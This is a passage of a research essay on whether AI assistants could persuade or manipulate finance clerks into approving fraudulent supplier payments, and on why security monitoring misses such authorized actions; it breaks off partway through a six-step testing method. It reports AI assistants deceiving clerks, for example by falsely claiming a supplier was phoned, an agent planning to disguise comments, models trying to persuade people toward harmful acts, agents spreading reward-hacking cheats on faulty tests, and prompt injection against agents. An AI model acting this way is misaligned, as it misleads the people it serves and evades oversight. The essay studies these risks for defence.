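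Poorly matched messages may explain part of the disagreement. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that donation appeals worked better when they fit the reader, but mismatched appeals did worse than generic ones. There is also little evidence. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study comparing AI with humans that explicitly personalized its messages, and most studies tested simple, one-off situations.

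Age and party allegiance give little information about a person. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that Claude and ChatGPT already store memories about their users. An assistant that has worked with a finance clerk for a year could have a record of which suppliers the clerk trusts and which checks the clerk skips when busy. These experiments did not test personalization based on such details, so the small political effect is weak evidence that personalization would have little effect in an office.

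### Would it work on an approver?

Approvers should be better protected than online volunteers because they have training, written procedures, colleagues to consult and something to lose. They may also have worked with the same AI tool for months. The best evidence on how professionals handle wrong AI advice comes from medicine.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT, which about 70% consulted, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six sets of suggestions. That group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half after adjustment. Because the trial compared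 bad advice with good advice, the group given errors might have scored no better with no advice at all. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

People can quickly come to trust an AI system's suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions before the mistakes began, whereas an approver may have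 had thousands of good answers from an AI office assistant, so long working relationships probably increase the risk. However, the radiologists had no colleague to consult and were not treating real patients.

In these medical studies, the AI made wrong suggestions but did not defend them. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to check GPT-4's recommendation in a business case. When they questioned it, the model tended to defend its answer with more data, and then with apologies and flattery. The article does not report how many consultants made a worse decision as a result. Still, asking an assistant to confirm its advice seems like a poor way to check it.

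Even if all these results are correct, an AI might not be able to persuade a trained clerk to make a bad payment. Participants risked only an opinion or a few pence, while a clerk may risk a job. Changes in opinion are also a poor predictor of action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI increased the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and behavior.

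The skeptic's strongest argument is that procedures can prevent harm even after an AI has persuaded someone. A phone call to the supplier can expose a false account number even if the clerk believes everything the assistant wrote. A colleague who never saw the conversation can stop the payment, as the back office did at the New York investment bank. Checks like these matter because, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to AI when its answers are harder to verify.

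That argument holds only if people carry out the checks. In variant C, the assistant falsely reports that someone has already made the call. At Fideuram, the chairman and the finance department both had to act before the money left, and both did. So an AI adviser could probably lead an approver who relies on it alone to make more mistakes. We don't know how far ordinary procedures would reduce that effect.

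An experiment inside companies could settle the matter. With the agreement of employers and staff, researchers would slip false requests to change suppliers' bank details into finance clerks' normal work and block any resulting payments. The clerks would use an AI assistant they had already worked with for months, and it would be right about nearly everything else. For each false request, the researchers would randomly assign the assistant to stay silent, give a neutral summary or argue for approval. In another group, a human colleague would argue for approval, to show whether the AI's argument had more effect than a person's. Some clerks would have to phone the supplier before approving, while others could use their own judgment.

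The researchers would count how many false changes got through and how many calls the clerks skipped. If clerks normally approved 5% of false requests and the assistant's arguments doubled that, the study would need roughly 430 false requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several companies would probably have to take part. The skeptic would be right that procedures matter more than persuasion if the assistant's arguments increased errors only where the phone call was optional, but wrong if errors also rose where the call was compulsory, because clerks recorded calls they had never made.

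## When is persuasion manipulation, and how is it measured?

The persuasion experiments counted every change of mind, whether the AI had argued fairly or played on someone's fears. Distinguishing the two requires a definition of manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on one. An assistant could therefore pass a test built on one definition and fail a test built on another.

### Four accounts

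The simplest idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The philosopher Robert Noggle, who also defends a theory of manipulation, reviews this idea and its rivals in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). If "bypass" means that the target doesn't deliberate at all, the idea covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising as films portray them, but almost nothing that people actually do to one another. Someone being guilt-tripped, for example, is still thinking. If it means any influence other than reasons and evidence, the idea covers too much, including graphic warnings about smoking and a smart outfit at a job interview. The philosopher Massimo Renzo drops the idea of a bypass and argues that a manipulator uses the target's reasoning while interfering with its response to the reasons that really apply.

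Noggle's 1996 account treats manipulation as trickery, an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions "fall short of these ideals", meaning the standards each kind of mental state ought to meet. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. Deception is therefore only one kind of manipulation. Noggle judges whether a state of mind is faulty by the manipulator's own view of it, while other defenders of the trickery account prefer an objective standard.

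Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, object that leading someone to a worse choice isn't always manipulation, and that people can also be manipulated into better choices. In their example, a person loves martinis but ought not to drink. Some friends openly tempt the person by parading martinis in front of them, so a person who gives in has still made the decision. Other friends secretly plan to keep the person sober, and post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them. These friends have manipulated the person, even though the person stays sober and agrees that this is the better choice.

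Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions, typically by exploiting a weakness such as a cognitive bias or a strong emotion. People who know about an influence can weigh it like any other consideration. The drawback of this definition is that it excludes a blatant guilt trip, which most people would call manipulation.

Guilt trips and nagging fit better with a fourth account, which defines manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King, writing on medical consent in 1986, imagined a physician who will plainly be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice and could refuse, but agrees because refusing would be awkward. Most philosophers who discuss such cases claim only that some manipulation is pressure, which leaves open what pressure and trickery have in common.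 Noggle has more recently argued that both work by inducing a mistake, since a person who yields to pressure acts against their own better judgment. Others, such as Shlomo Cohen, doubt that any single definition will cover every case.

### Four acts at the clerk's desk

The accounts come apart when applied to the finance clerk who must approve a supplier's new bank details. Suppose the assistant does one of four things:

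- **False urgency.** It tells the clerk that the supplier will stop deliveries unless the change goes through within the hour. The supplier has said no such thing.
- **Flattery.** It tells a hesitating clerk that someone with such good judgment hardly needs to phone the supplier.
- **Selective truth.** It lists accurate details in favor of the change and leaves out that the account is in another company's name (variant D).
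- **Sincere mistake.** It misreads a scanned letter and reports that the account belongs to the supplier.

| Act | Bypasses reason? | Trickery? | Hidden influence? | Pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False urgency | Loosely: the clerk still thinks, but in haste | Yes: a false belief and needless alarm | Yes: the clerk can't tell that the deadline is invented | Yes: delay seems costly |
| Flattery | Loosely: praise is no reason to approve | Yes, if it makes the clerk overconfident | Only if the clerk misses its purpose | Rarely |
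| Selective truth | No: the clerk reasons from true facts | Yes: it directs attention to the wrong facts | Yes: the clerk can't see the selection | No |
| Sincere mistake | No | Not on Noggle's version | No: nobody means to hide anything | No |

False urgency is manipulation on almost any view. Selective truth is harder to classify, because manipulation is commonly summarized as getting around a person's reasoning, and the clerk may reason perfectly well from what is on the screen. Someone might also defend the assistant by saying that every summary leaves something out.

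The encyclopedia entry answers a similar defense of "nudges", small changes in how a choice looks that steer people toward one option. Passengers on a packed subway car can't avoid bumping into one another, but that does not excuse Jones, who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door to make them late for the interview. Likewise, an assistant has to leave out some facts, but that does not excuse leaving out the one that would stop the payment. It seems best to read the shorthand broadly, in Renzo's spirit, because someone who controls which facts a person reasons from can get around that reasoning without interrupting it.

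A human colleague's sincere mistake is usually easy to distinguish from manipulation. But Michael Klenk holds that manipulators are often merely careless, using whatever works on the target while disregarding whether it gives the target good reasons. An AI assistant might say that an account is "verified" without having checked anything, because confident answers have tended to please users. Such a claim falls between an honest misreading and a planned lie, and AI systems may well make a lot of them.

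### Can a system without clear intentions manipulate?

Under Noggle's 1996 definition, a manipulator must regard the induced belief as faulty, and under Susser and colleagues' definition, a manipulator must intend the influence to be hidden. It is unclear whether a language model regards or intends anything in the ordinary sense. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) take up this problem in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They are interested in systems that manipulate even though no designer wanted them to. This could happen in at least two ways. Models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of manipulation. Developers also train models to win approval from human raters, who may approve a wrong answer because it sounds authoritative.

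Carroll and colleagues sort the possible ingredients of a definition into incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. One way to find incentives is to draw a causal influence diagram, with nodes for the system's decision, for the features of the world that the decision affects, and for the reward. If a path runs from the decision through some feature to the reward, the system has an incentive to control that feature. For an assistant trained to cut the cost of handling invoices (variant B), one path would be:

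message → clerk's confidence → no phone call → lower cost → reward

The diagram shows that the assistant has an incentive to raise the clerk's confidence, but not that it has learned to do so. A system could also behave manipulatively by chance, without any incentive.

*Intent* is meant to fill that gap. On the working definition that Carroll and colleagues adopt, a system intends a behavior if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about consciousness or moral status, and that designers stay responsible for what they build. One stricter version, from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, says roughly that a system intended action *a* if it took *a*, had alternatives, and expected *a* to do at least as well as each of them:

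EU(*a*) ≥ EU(*a*′) for every available alternative *a*′

EU is expected utility, the average value of the results according to the system's own goals and beliefs about the world. Nobody can simply look up a language model's goals or beliefs.

A more practical approach is to change what an action achieves and see whether the behavior changes too. In variant C, the assistant falsely says that someone has already phoned the supplier. An investigator could rerun the case with software that requires a phone record regardless of what the assistant says. If the assistant stops making the false claim once it no longer speeds up the approval, the claim was probably a means of getting faster approval. Sometimes an agent's recorded reasoning makes such a rerun unnecessary. In the British test of July 2026, that reasoning included a plan to delay a second comment so that it would look independent, which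 clearly fits the working definition.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, since a person who knows about an influence and accepts it has simply been open to persuasion. Guilt trips are again a problem for this view, as *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out. Covertness is also hard to measure, because asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

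Identifying *harm* requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. This is easy for the clerk's employer, who would still have the money, but harder for a voter whose opinions shift, because people's views change anyway and any choice of baseline is partly a political judgment.

The dispute is mostly about whether manipulation requires intent. Without that requirement the definition is too broad, because a system trying things at random during training could do something covert, harmful and profitable once, by accident. But the requirement is hard to apply, since researchers don't agree on how to measure intent or how much of it is enough. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests relying instead on the intent of the designers or the user, the purpose of the product, or effects that somebody should have foreseen, as in negligence. This works well for variant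 A, where the fraudster's aim is plain, and fairly well for variant B, where the employer set the target. In variant C nobody wanted the clerk misled, so only foreseeability is left. As more evidence of unprompted deception becomes public, developers will find it harder to say that they could not have foreseen it.

### Turning a definition into an experiment

Experimenters can avoid the question of intent by giving the model an aim. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues did this at Google DeepMind with the company's Gemini 3 Pro in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, and they distinguish two kinds of harm.

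*Process harm* is the wrong done by trying to manipulate someone, whether or not the attempt works. *Outcome harm* occurs when the attempt succeeds and leaves the person with a belief or choice that is against their interests. Many philosophers accept that manipulation can wrong someone without leaving them worse off, as the example of the friends who secretly discourage drinking suggests. It is less clear why manipulation is wrong. Akbulut and colleagues appeal to autonomy, a person's ability to make up their own mind, but *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can fall for manipulation and remain fully autonomous.

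Propensity, the proxy for process harm, is the share of the model's responses that contain a manipulative tactic. Efficacy, the proxy for outcome harm, is how often people change their beliefs or actions. Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive" efficacy because it also includes changes produced by honest argument.

They ran nine studies, one for each combination of three countries and three subjects, with 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Each participant first placed their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions, with about a third in each:

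1. **Told to manipulate.** The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
2. **Hidden goal only.** The model had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions ruled out inventing misinformation or deceiving the participant.
3. **Cards.** Participants turned over information cards on a screen and never met the model. The cards also favored one side.

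Conversations ran for at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their view again and received two requests to act on it. They believed the second involved real bonus money. The funds, supplements and nonprofits were fictitious, as participants learned in a debriefing at the end.

| Subject | What participants judged | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money | Where the AI beat the cards |
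|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | A national policy proposal | Sign a petition | Donate some of a bonus | Both belief measures and the petition, in both AI conditions |
| Finance | How to split a hypothetical sum between a safe and a risky fund | See a financial adviser | Invest an extra bonus in the chosen split | Both belief measures and the investment, in both AI conditions |
| Health | Which of two food supplements to prefer | See a health adviser | Give up some of a bonus for a trial supply | Reversed beliefs only, when told to manipulate |

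The two belief measures apply to different people. Someone who started on the opposite side from the model could *reverse* their view by crossing the midpoint. Someone who started neutral or on the model's side could only *strengthen* it. For each measure, the researchers reported an odds ratio. If a share *p* of people changed after talking to the model and a share *q* changed after reading the cards, the ratio is

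[*p* / (1 − *p*)] ÷ [*q* / (1 − *q*)]

A value of 1 means that the conversation made no difference compared with the cards.

To measure propensity, another language model read the responses and looked for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
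- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers checked this judge against 5,401 human annotations of 499 earlier responses. They had validated it only on public policy, so they scored only the policy conversations.

### What the conversations showed

Gemini 3 Pro used at least one of the eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its responses when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Appeals to fear, maligning others and appeals to guilt were the most common in both conditions. Because the hidden goal gave the model a side to argue for, the 8.8% rate is weak evidence of how often an assistant with no such goal would manipulate anyone.

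The figure is also a share of responses, and a person reads several in a conversation. If each response independently had an 8.8% chance of containing a tactic, about 37% of five-response conversations would contain at least one (1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵). Tactics probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the true share lower.

Instructing the model to manipulate more than tripled its manipulative responses but had surprisingly little effect on the results. In public policy, the only subject with both measures, the two AI conditions did not differ significantly on any outcome. In the other two subjects, the model instructed to manipulate was reportedly better at strengthening beliefs about the funds and reversing beliefs about the supplements. The study could have missed a modest effect of the tactics, because each condition had roughly 3,400 people across three subjects and each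 belief measure covered only some of them.

Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it cast doubt on their surroundings or maligned others. No tactic was significantly associated with what participants did. The tactics were not assigned at random, so these results don't show that guilt backfires. The model may have used guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting.

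Still, counting manipulative tactics is a poor way to predict how many people will change their minds. This fits the evidence that AI systems persuade mostly by supplying a lot of information quickly, which none of the eight tactics describes. A developer who halves the count may reduce process harm without making the model any less able to talk a clerk into a bad payment.

The eight tactics also leave out flattery and selective truth. Omitting selective truth is a serious gap because every condition involved it. The model argued for one side without telling participants it had been assigned a side, and the cards also favored one side. On the hidden-influence account, a conversation could be manipulative without using any of the eight tactics. Because the comparison group also got a slanted selection, the study can't show how much harm such a selection does. Measuring variant D would take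 another group that reads a balanced selection.

The model had its strongest effects in finance, weaker ones in public policy and the weakest in health. When given only a hidden goal, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's beliefs about supplements. The cards may explain part of this ranking, because the health cards were presented as reviews from focus groups and were unusually persuasive, which left the model less room to beat them. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health, possibly because of its built-in safeguards. In finance, a conversation may simply have helped people understand the technical details better than cards could. The finance result is the closest to a payment decision, but it doesn't mean that people are especially easy to manipulate about money.

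Success in one subject therefore doesn't predict success in another, and the same may be true of countries. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons measured how often people changed their views or acted, not how much the AI added beyond the cards, so some of the gap may reflect how people in each country respond to studies like this. A developer who has tested political persuasion in Britain still knows little about how well its model would persuade accounting staff in Mumbai.

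In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, King (2026) cautions that behavior in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behavior outside it. King adds that the company separately tests its safeguards on dangerous subjects such as terrorism.

### Testing willingness alone

Researchers can't ethically measure whether persuasion succeeds on those subjects, because success would mean talking a real person into violence. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the nonprofit FAR.AI and its academic partners, introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which tests only whether a model will try. Another language model plays the person being persuaded, so nobody is at risk.

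The test has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial views, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone would condemn. The model under test is told to persuade a user of one statement. A second model plays the user and starts out strongly opposed, with a belief of 20 or less out of 100. A third model reads each message and decides whether it is a persuasion attempt, meaning content that appears intended to shape someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. Separate software identifies refusals.

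The judge agreed with the majority of three human readers 84% of the time on a sample that included many difficult cases. But it could not grade the intensity of an attempt. Its ratings on a 100-point scale were right about 2% of the time for GPT-4o's messages, so the test records only whether an attempt took place.

In one comparison, GPT-4o refused every request for direct help with the 100 most harmful acts, but it tried to persuade the simulated user to commit 59 of them. At the time, its developer had apparently trained it much more to recognize requests for help with a crime than requests to persuade someone else to commit one.

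Newer models did better, except for Gemini 3 Pro. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade in the most harmful category. Gemini 3 Pro made them about 90% of the time when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length. An earlier version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made them 35% of the time. These results date from February 2026, and none appear to be public for the models that have since replaced GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

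It is unclear whether Gemini 3 Pro was better at persuading as well as willing to do it. Google's safety report on the model said the company saw no evidence that it was better. Kowal and colleagues reply that the odds of reversing someone's belief had more than doubled compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that Google had tested too few people to show a significant difference. They think the most likely explanation is that the new model was more persuasive. The estimate points that way, but its error bars cover almost the whole chart, so it is weak evidence for either side.

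Both research groups measure what a model tries to do. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulative tactics, regardless of the position the model argues for. Kowal and colleagues count any attempt to argue for a given position, including calm and honest arguments. Their test shows only what a model does when someone instructs it to persuade, so it is a good test of misuse by a person, as in variant A, but a poor guide to variant C, where the assistant lies unprompted. They acknowledge that covert persuasion by a misaligned system would need other tests.

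For approvers, the most relevant category is undermining human control, which includes the statement that the user should grant the AI full access to a computer system. Progress was slower there, with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refusing to argue for such statements or for conspiracy theories only 15% to 20% of the time, up from almost never. A request to argue that a supplier's new bank details are in order would look even more harmless. Every model in the 2025 tests correctly agreed to argue for the harmless statements, so a test of refusals won't identify an assistant that misleads a clerk about an ordinary invoice.

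## What does security monitoring see when every action is authorized?

The methods companies usually use to monitor their computers for intruders would find little wrong when a finance clerk approves a false bank account on an AI assistant's advice. If testing the model in advance doesn't reveal that it misleads clerks about ordinary invoices, this monitoring may not catch the harm as it happens either.

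### What the monitors would record

Security engineers identify known attacks by writing *signatures*, patterns such as a fragment of hostile code. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), a paper about Google's system for detecting insider threats, describes such rules as excellent at finding the specific behavior they target. But engineers can write a rule only for an attack they can describe, and a persuasive paragraph about an invoice has no fixed pattern for a rule to match.

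*Anomaly detection* compares activity with what is normal for a person, program or network. In the British test of July 2026, an alert about unusual network traffic led staff to shut down the runs. No similar alert flagged the agent's messages to the software maintainer. Security teams usually also use access rules and audit logs.

| Method | What it checks or records | Result in the clerk's case |
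|---|---|---|
| Attack signatures | Whether files or traffic match a known attack | No match |
| Anomaly detection | Whether the activity is unusual | Possibly a flag on the new account number |
| Access rules | Whether this person may do this | Allowed |
| Audit log | Who did what, and when | A valid login, an approval and a payment |

Most of these entries are unremarkable because both employees used their own logins for permitted work. Anomaly detection is the most likely exception, but suppliers do change banks, and approving such changes is part of the clerk's job. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026) found that 82% of organizations used some form of data analysis against fraud, and roughly half used anomaly detection or automated red flags.

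### Lessons from insider threats

Employees who leak data usually have permission to open the files they take, so research on insider threats is the closest precedent. Google has used Facade since 2018 to look for both dishonest employees and honest ones who have been tricked.

Facade assigns an anomaly score each time a person opens a document, database table or internal web service. One neural network turns facts about the person, such as their role, team and meetings, into a list of numbers. Another does the same for the resource, based on who has opened it before. The score is the distance between the two lists, so an engineer who opens a plan from an unrelated team gets a higher score than one who opens a plan from a team they work with. Google had too few real attacks to learn from, so it trained the system on normal activity and artificial mismatches between people and resources.

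To test Facade, 15 Google employees volunteered to look for sensitive information outside their normal work, using the access they already had. If analysts had investigated the ten highest-ranked people each day, they would have found 3 or 4 of the 15, assuming they recognized every attacker they investigated. That is impressive in a company with more than 100,000 employees, but most of the volunteers would have gone undetected, even though they were doing the kind of thing Facade detects best. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade can't detect malicious acts that look like everyday work, as the clerk's approval does. Facade also doesn't cover AI agents, because it describes people largely through their coworkers.

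An AI assistant could also weaken a system like this. Facade discards a suspicious event if several people with similar coworkers do similar things at about the same time, on the assumption that compromising several people is much harder than compromising one. That assumption is weaker when one assistant advises the whole finance department and can give every clerk the same bad advice. Facade also learns what is normal from past behavior. When the researchers copied the simulated attacks into its training data 256 times, labeled as normal, it became worse than chance at finding them. If an assistant has always played down phone checks to save money, as in variant B, the detector could likewise learn to treat the resulting behavior as normal.

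People, rather than software, expose most known insider fraud. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organizations they worked for. Tips first exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and reviews by managers 13%. All other methods, including automated monitoring, found less than 30% combined. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection.

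These figures leave out frauds that nobody found. A deceived clerk also differs from a dishonest one because colleagues have seen nothing suspicious, so nobody inside the company has a reason to report the fraud. The tip would probably come from the supplier, asking why it hasn't been paid. Vendors supplied 11% of tips in ACFE's cases.

### Ninety right alerts in ten thousand

Payments induced by deception are also rare, so most of a detector's alerts can be false. Suppose a company makes one million payments, 100 of them because someone was deceived, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would correctly flag 90 payments and wrongly flag 9,999. The 1% is realistic, since Kantchelian and colleagues report that published insider-threat systems often have false-positive rates of about that size.

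- Correct alerts: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- False alerts: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of alerts that are correct: 90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

In one example, a detector checks one million payments, 100 of which involve deception. It flags 90% of the deceived payments and 1% of the honest ones, so only about one in 112 of its 10,089 alerts is correct. That share is much lower than many people would expect because they overlook how rare deception is. Even catching all 100 deceived payments would raise it only to about 1%, because nearly all the alerts are false alarms. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion detection.

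| Payments monitored | Deceived payments caught | Honest payments flagged | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| All 1,000,000 | 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| All 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.01% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 20,000 first payments to a new account | 90% | 1% | 90 | 199 | 31% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more, but usually means missing more real cases. When Google's researchers simulated reviewing one event in 10,000, they found almost 10% of the attack events in one of their four scenarios. The third row is therefore more realistic than the second. The last row assumes that all 100 deceived payments were among 20,000 first payments to new accounts. Monitoring only those payments makes the alerts much more useful without improving the detector.

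Reviewing 10,089 alerts at ten minutes each would take about 1,680 hours, or roughly one employee's working year, which may be manageable. Judging each alert in that time is harder. Rereading the approval will show only that it was in order, so the reviewer has to find out something new, for example by phoning the supplier. Someone who has made a hundred such calls without finding a problem may also stop taking the alerts seriously.

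Summary scores can hide how many threats a model misses and how many people it flags. The test data in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) contained four threats among 385 log entries, so a model that called every entry harmless would have been 99% accurate. The two models tested found all four threats, but one raised false alarms on just over 10% of the harmless entries, or about 40. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) used artificial company data to compare models on F1, a score that combines the share of threats found with the share of alerts that are correct. Two models tied at 0.80, but one escalated three people for investigation and the other escalated 41.

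Some monitoring of AI agents does much better. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors AI agents used at a company. Analysts judged 34% of its alerts to be real problems, 17% to be real but not malicious (mostly tests by the company's own security staff), and 49% to be false. The most common real problem was an exposed credential, such as a password, which is much easier to recognize in a transcript than bad advice.

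Even a correct alert may not stop an authorized payment. In *Combatting Fraud in a Perfect Storm*, by the international accountancy body ACCA, the chief executive of an Irish credit union recalls warning a member about a romance scam. The member insisted on transferring their savings, and the credit union could not legally block the payment.

### When software is the one persuaded

Access checks have the same weakness when software replaces the clerk. The compiler in Hardy's story passed its access check and overwrote the billing file for a user. It was a *confused deputy*, a program that has authority for one purpose and mistakenly uses it for someone who lacks it.

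The experience convinced Hardy that computers needed *capabilities*. A capability is a token that both identifies an object and gives its holder permission to use it. A user who wants debugging output in a certain file must give the compiler the token for that file. The user has no token for the billing file, so the user can't make the compiler write the output there. According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, capability systems protect against this problem, while access-control lists, which state who may use each object, do not.

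This remedy requires the program to track which authority belongs to which request. That is difficult with a language model because the deployer's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and the results of earlier steps all reach it as text in a shared context. Prompt injection exploits this mixing. An attacker can place text that reads like an instruction in an e-mail, web page or support ticket, without contacting the agent directly. When an agent later retrieves the text, the model may follow it instead of treating it as information.

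Allahbakhsh and colleagues note that security assistants routinely read material that attackers can write, including file names and e-mail headers, so the monitor can be a target too. Researchers have tried to make models rank instructions by source, or to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data in the input. Allahbakhsh and colleagues consider the separation fragile and hard to validate when a task has many steps.

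People disagree about whether prompt injection is a breach. One argument that it is one is that the attacker gains the use of a program's authority without its owner's consent. Another is the precedent of SQL injection, where an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary form. Security specialists treat that as exploiting a software flaw, even though anyone may fill in the form. And if developers have trained a model to ignore instructions in documents, an attacker who gets it to obey them has arguably bypassed a barrier.

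Those who see prompt injection as persuasion can argue that the attacker stole no password, changed no code and used a channel that was open on purpose. A programmer can fix a SQL injection flaw by making the database treat the input strictly as data, but a language model has to interpret what it reads, and may follow the same text one time and ignore it another. In that respect, prompt injection is more like deceiving an employee than exploiting a software flaw.

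The most useful test of whether a prompt injection is a breach is whether the attacker bypassed a technical control. It was a breach if the attacker got around software outside the model that prevented the agent from acting on incoming text. If the agent was free to act on anything it read, the injection was closer to persuasion. A model's training falls in between, though it seems more like an employee's training than a lock. Courts may draw the line elsewhere when they apply hacking statutes.

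### The Indian payment warning

Real attacks can combine unauthorized changes with authorized payments. A November 20, 2026 advisory from CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team, describes attackers who altered business records or the approval relationships that determine payments, then let the legitimate payment process run. The targets included companies that support government-linked payments and platforms that pay vendors. CERT-In warns that such a transaction may pass the usual checks, and tells organizations to verify the underlying records as well as the payment request.

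Altering the record does not qualify as harm without a breach because nobody had authorized it, even if the attackers broke no technical barrier. But once the false record was in place, an employee who approved the payment was acting within their permissions. Monitoring is more likely to catch the altered record than the payment that followed.

AI's role in these payments is less clear. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) attributes them to AI-assisted attacks, but CERT-In says its findings about AI-driven hacking tools came from separate investigations. The article does give grounds for suspecting a link. It cites India's cybercrime coordination center on AI-assisted breaches in which intruders exploited unpatched software or badly configured servers and then targeted systems that disburse funds. CERT-In did not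 give a total for the losses or identify the attackers. Its warning is good evidence that criminals abuse trusted payment processes, but not that an AI persuaded anyone to approve a payment.

### Cheating that spreads through shared work

AI agents can also lead one another to misbehave without an attacker. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

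In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The agents were meant to read this record, so an access log would have shown nothing wrong. The cheating spread more by imitation than by persuasion. When the cheater also recommended the cheat in a chat message, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message.

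An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, which was nearly always labeled as rejected. A monitor that flags bad work but leaves it where other agents can read it may therefore help the behavior spread. Signature-based detection might not help either, because every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote its own code instead of copying.

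Warnings from honest agents helped, but they helped less when the record marked the cheat as accepted. After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. To stop this kind of spread, a company should probably correct the record as well as issue a warning.

Cheating does not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Evidence is mixed on whether the effect carries over to new problems. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. But in networks of 256 agents, where cheating had spread between neighbors on the first problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

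Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so office agents might be less likely to copy a colleague that skips a phone check. If they did copy it, the logs would show agents reading a shared file and approving changes, both of which they were allowed to do.

### Testing whether the purpose survives

Since the logs can look normal while the purpose fails, Allahbakhsh and colleagues proposed in July 2026 that penetration testers, who attack systems with their owners' consent, should test for violated objectives as well as compromised resources. Their method has six steps, which a company could apply to invoices as follows:

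1. State the objective: no money goes to an account that the supplier has not confirmed.
2. List the AI behavior that affects it, such as the assistant's summaries and recommendations.
3. List the ways an attacker could influence that behavior, such as e-mails and scanned letters.
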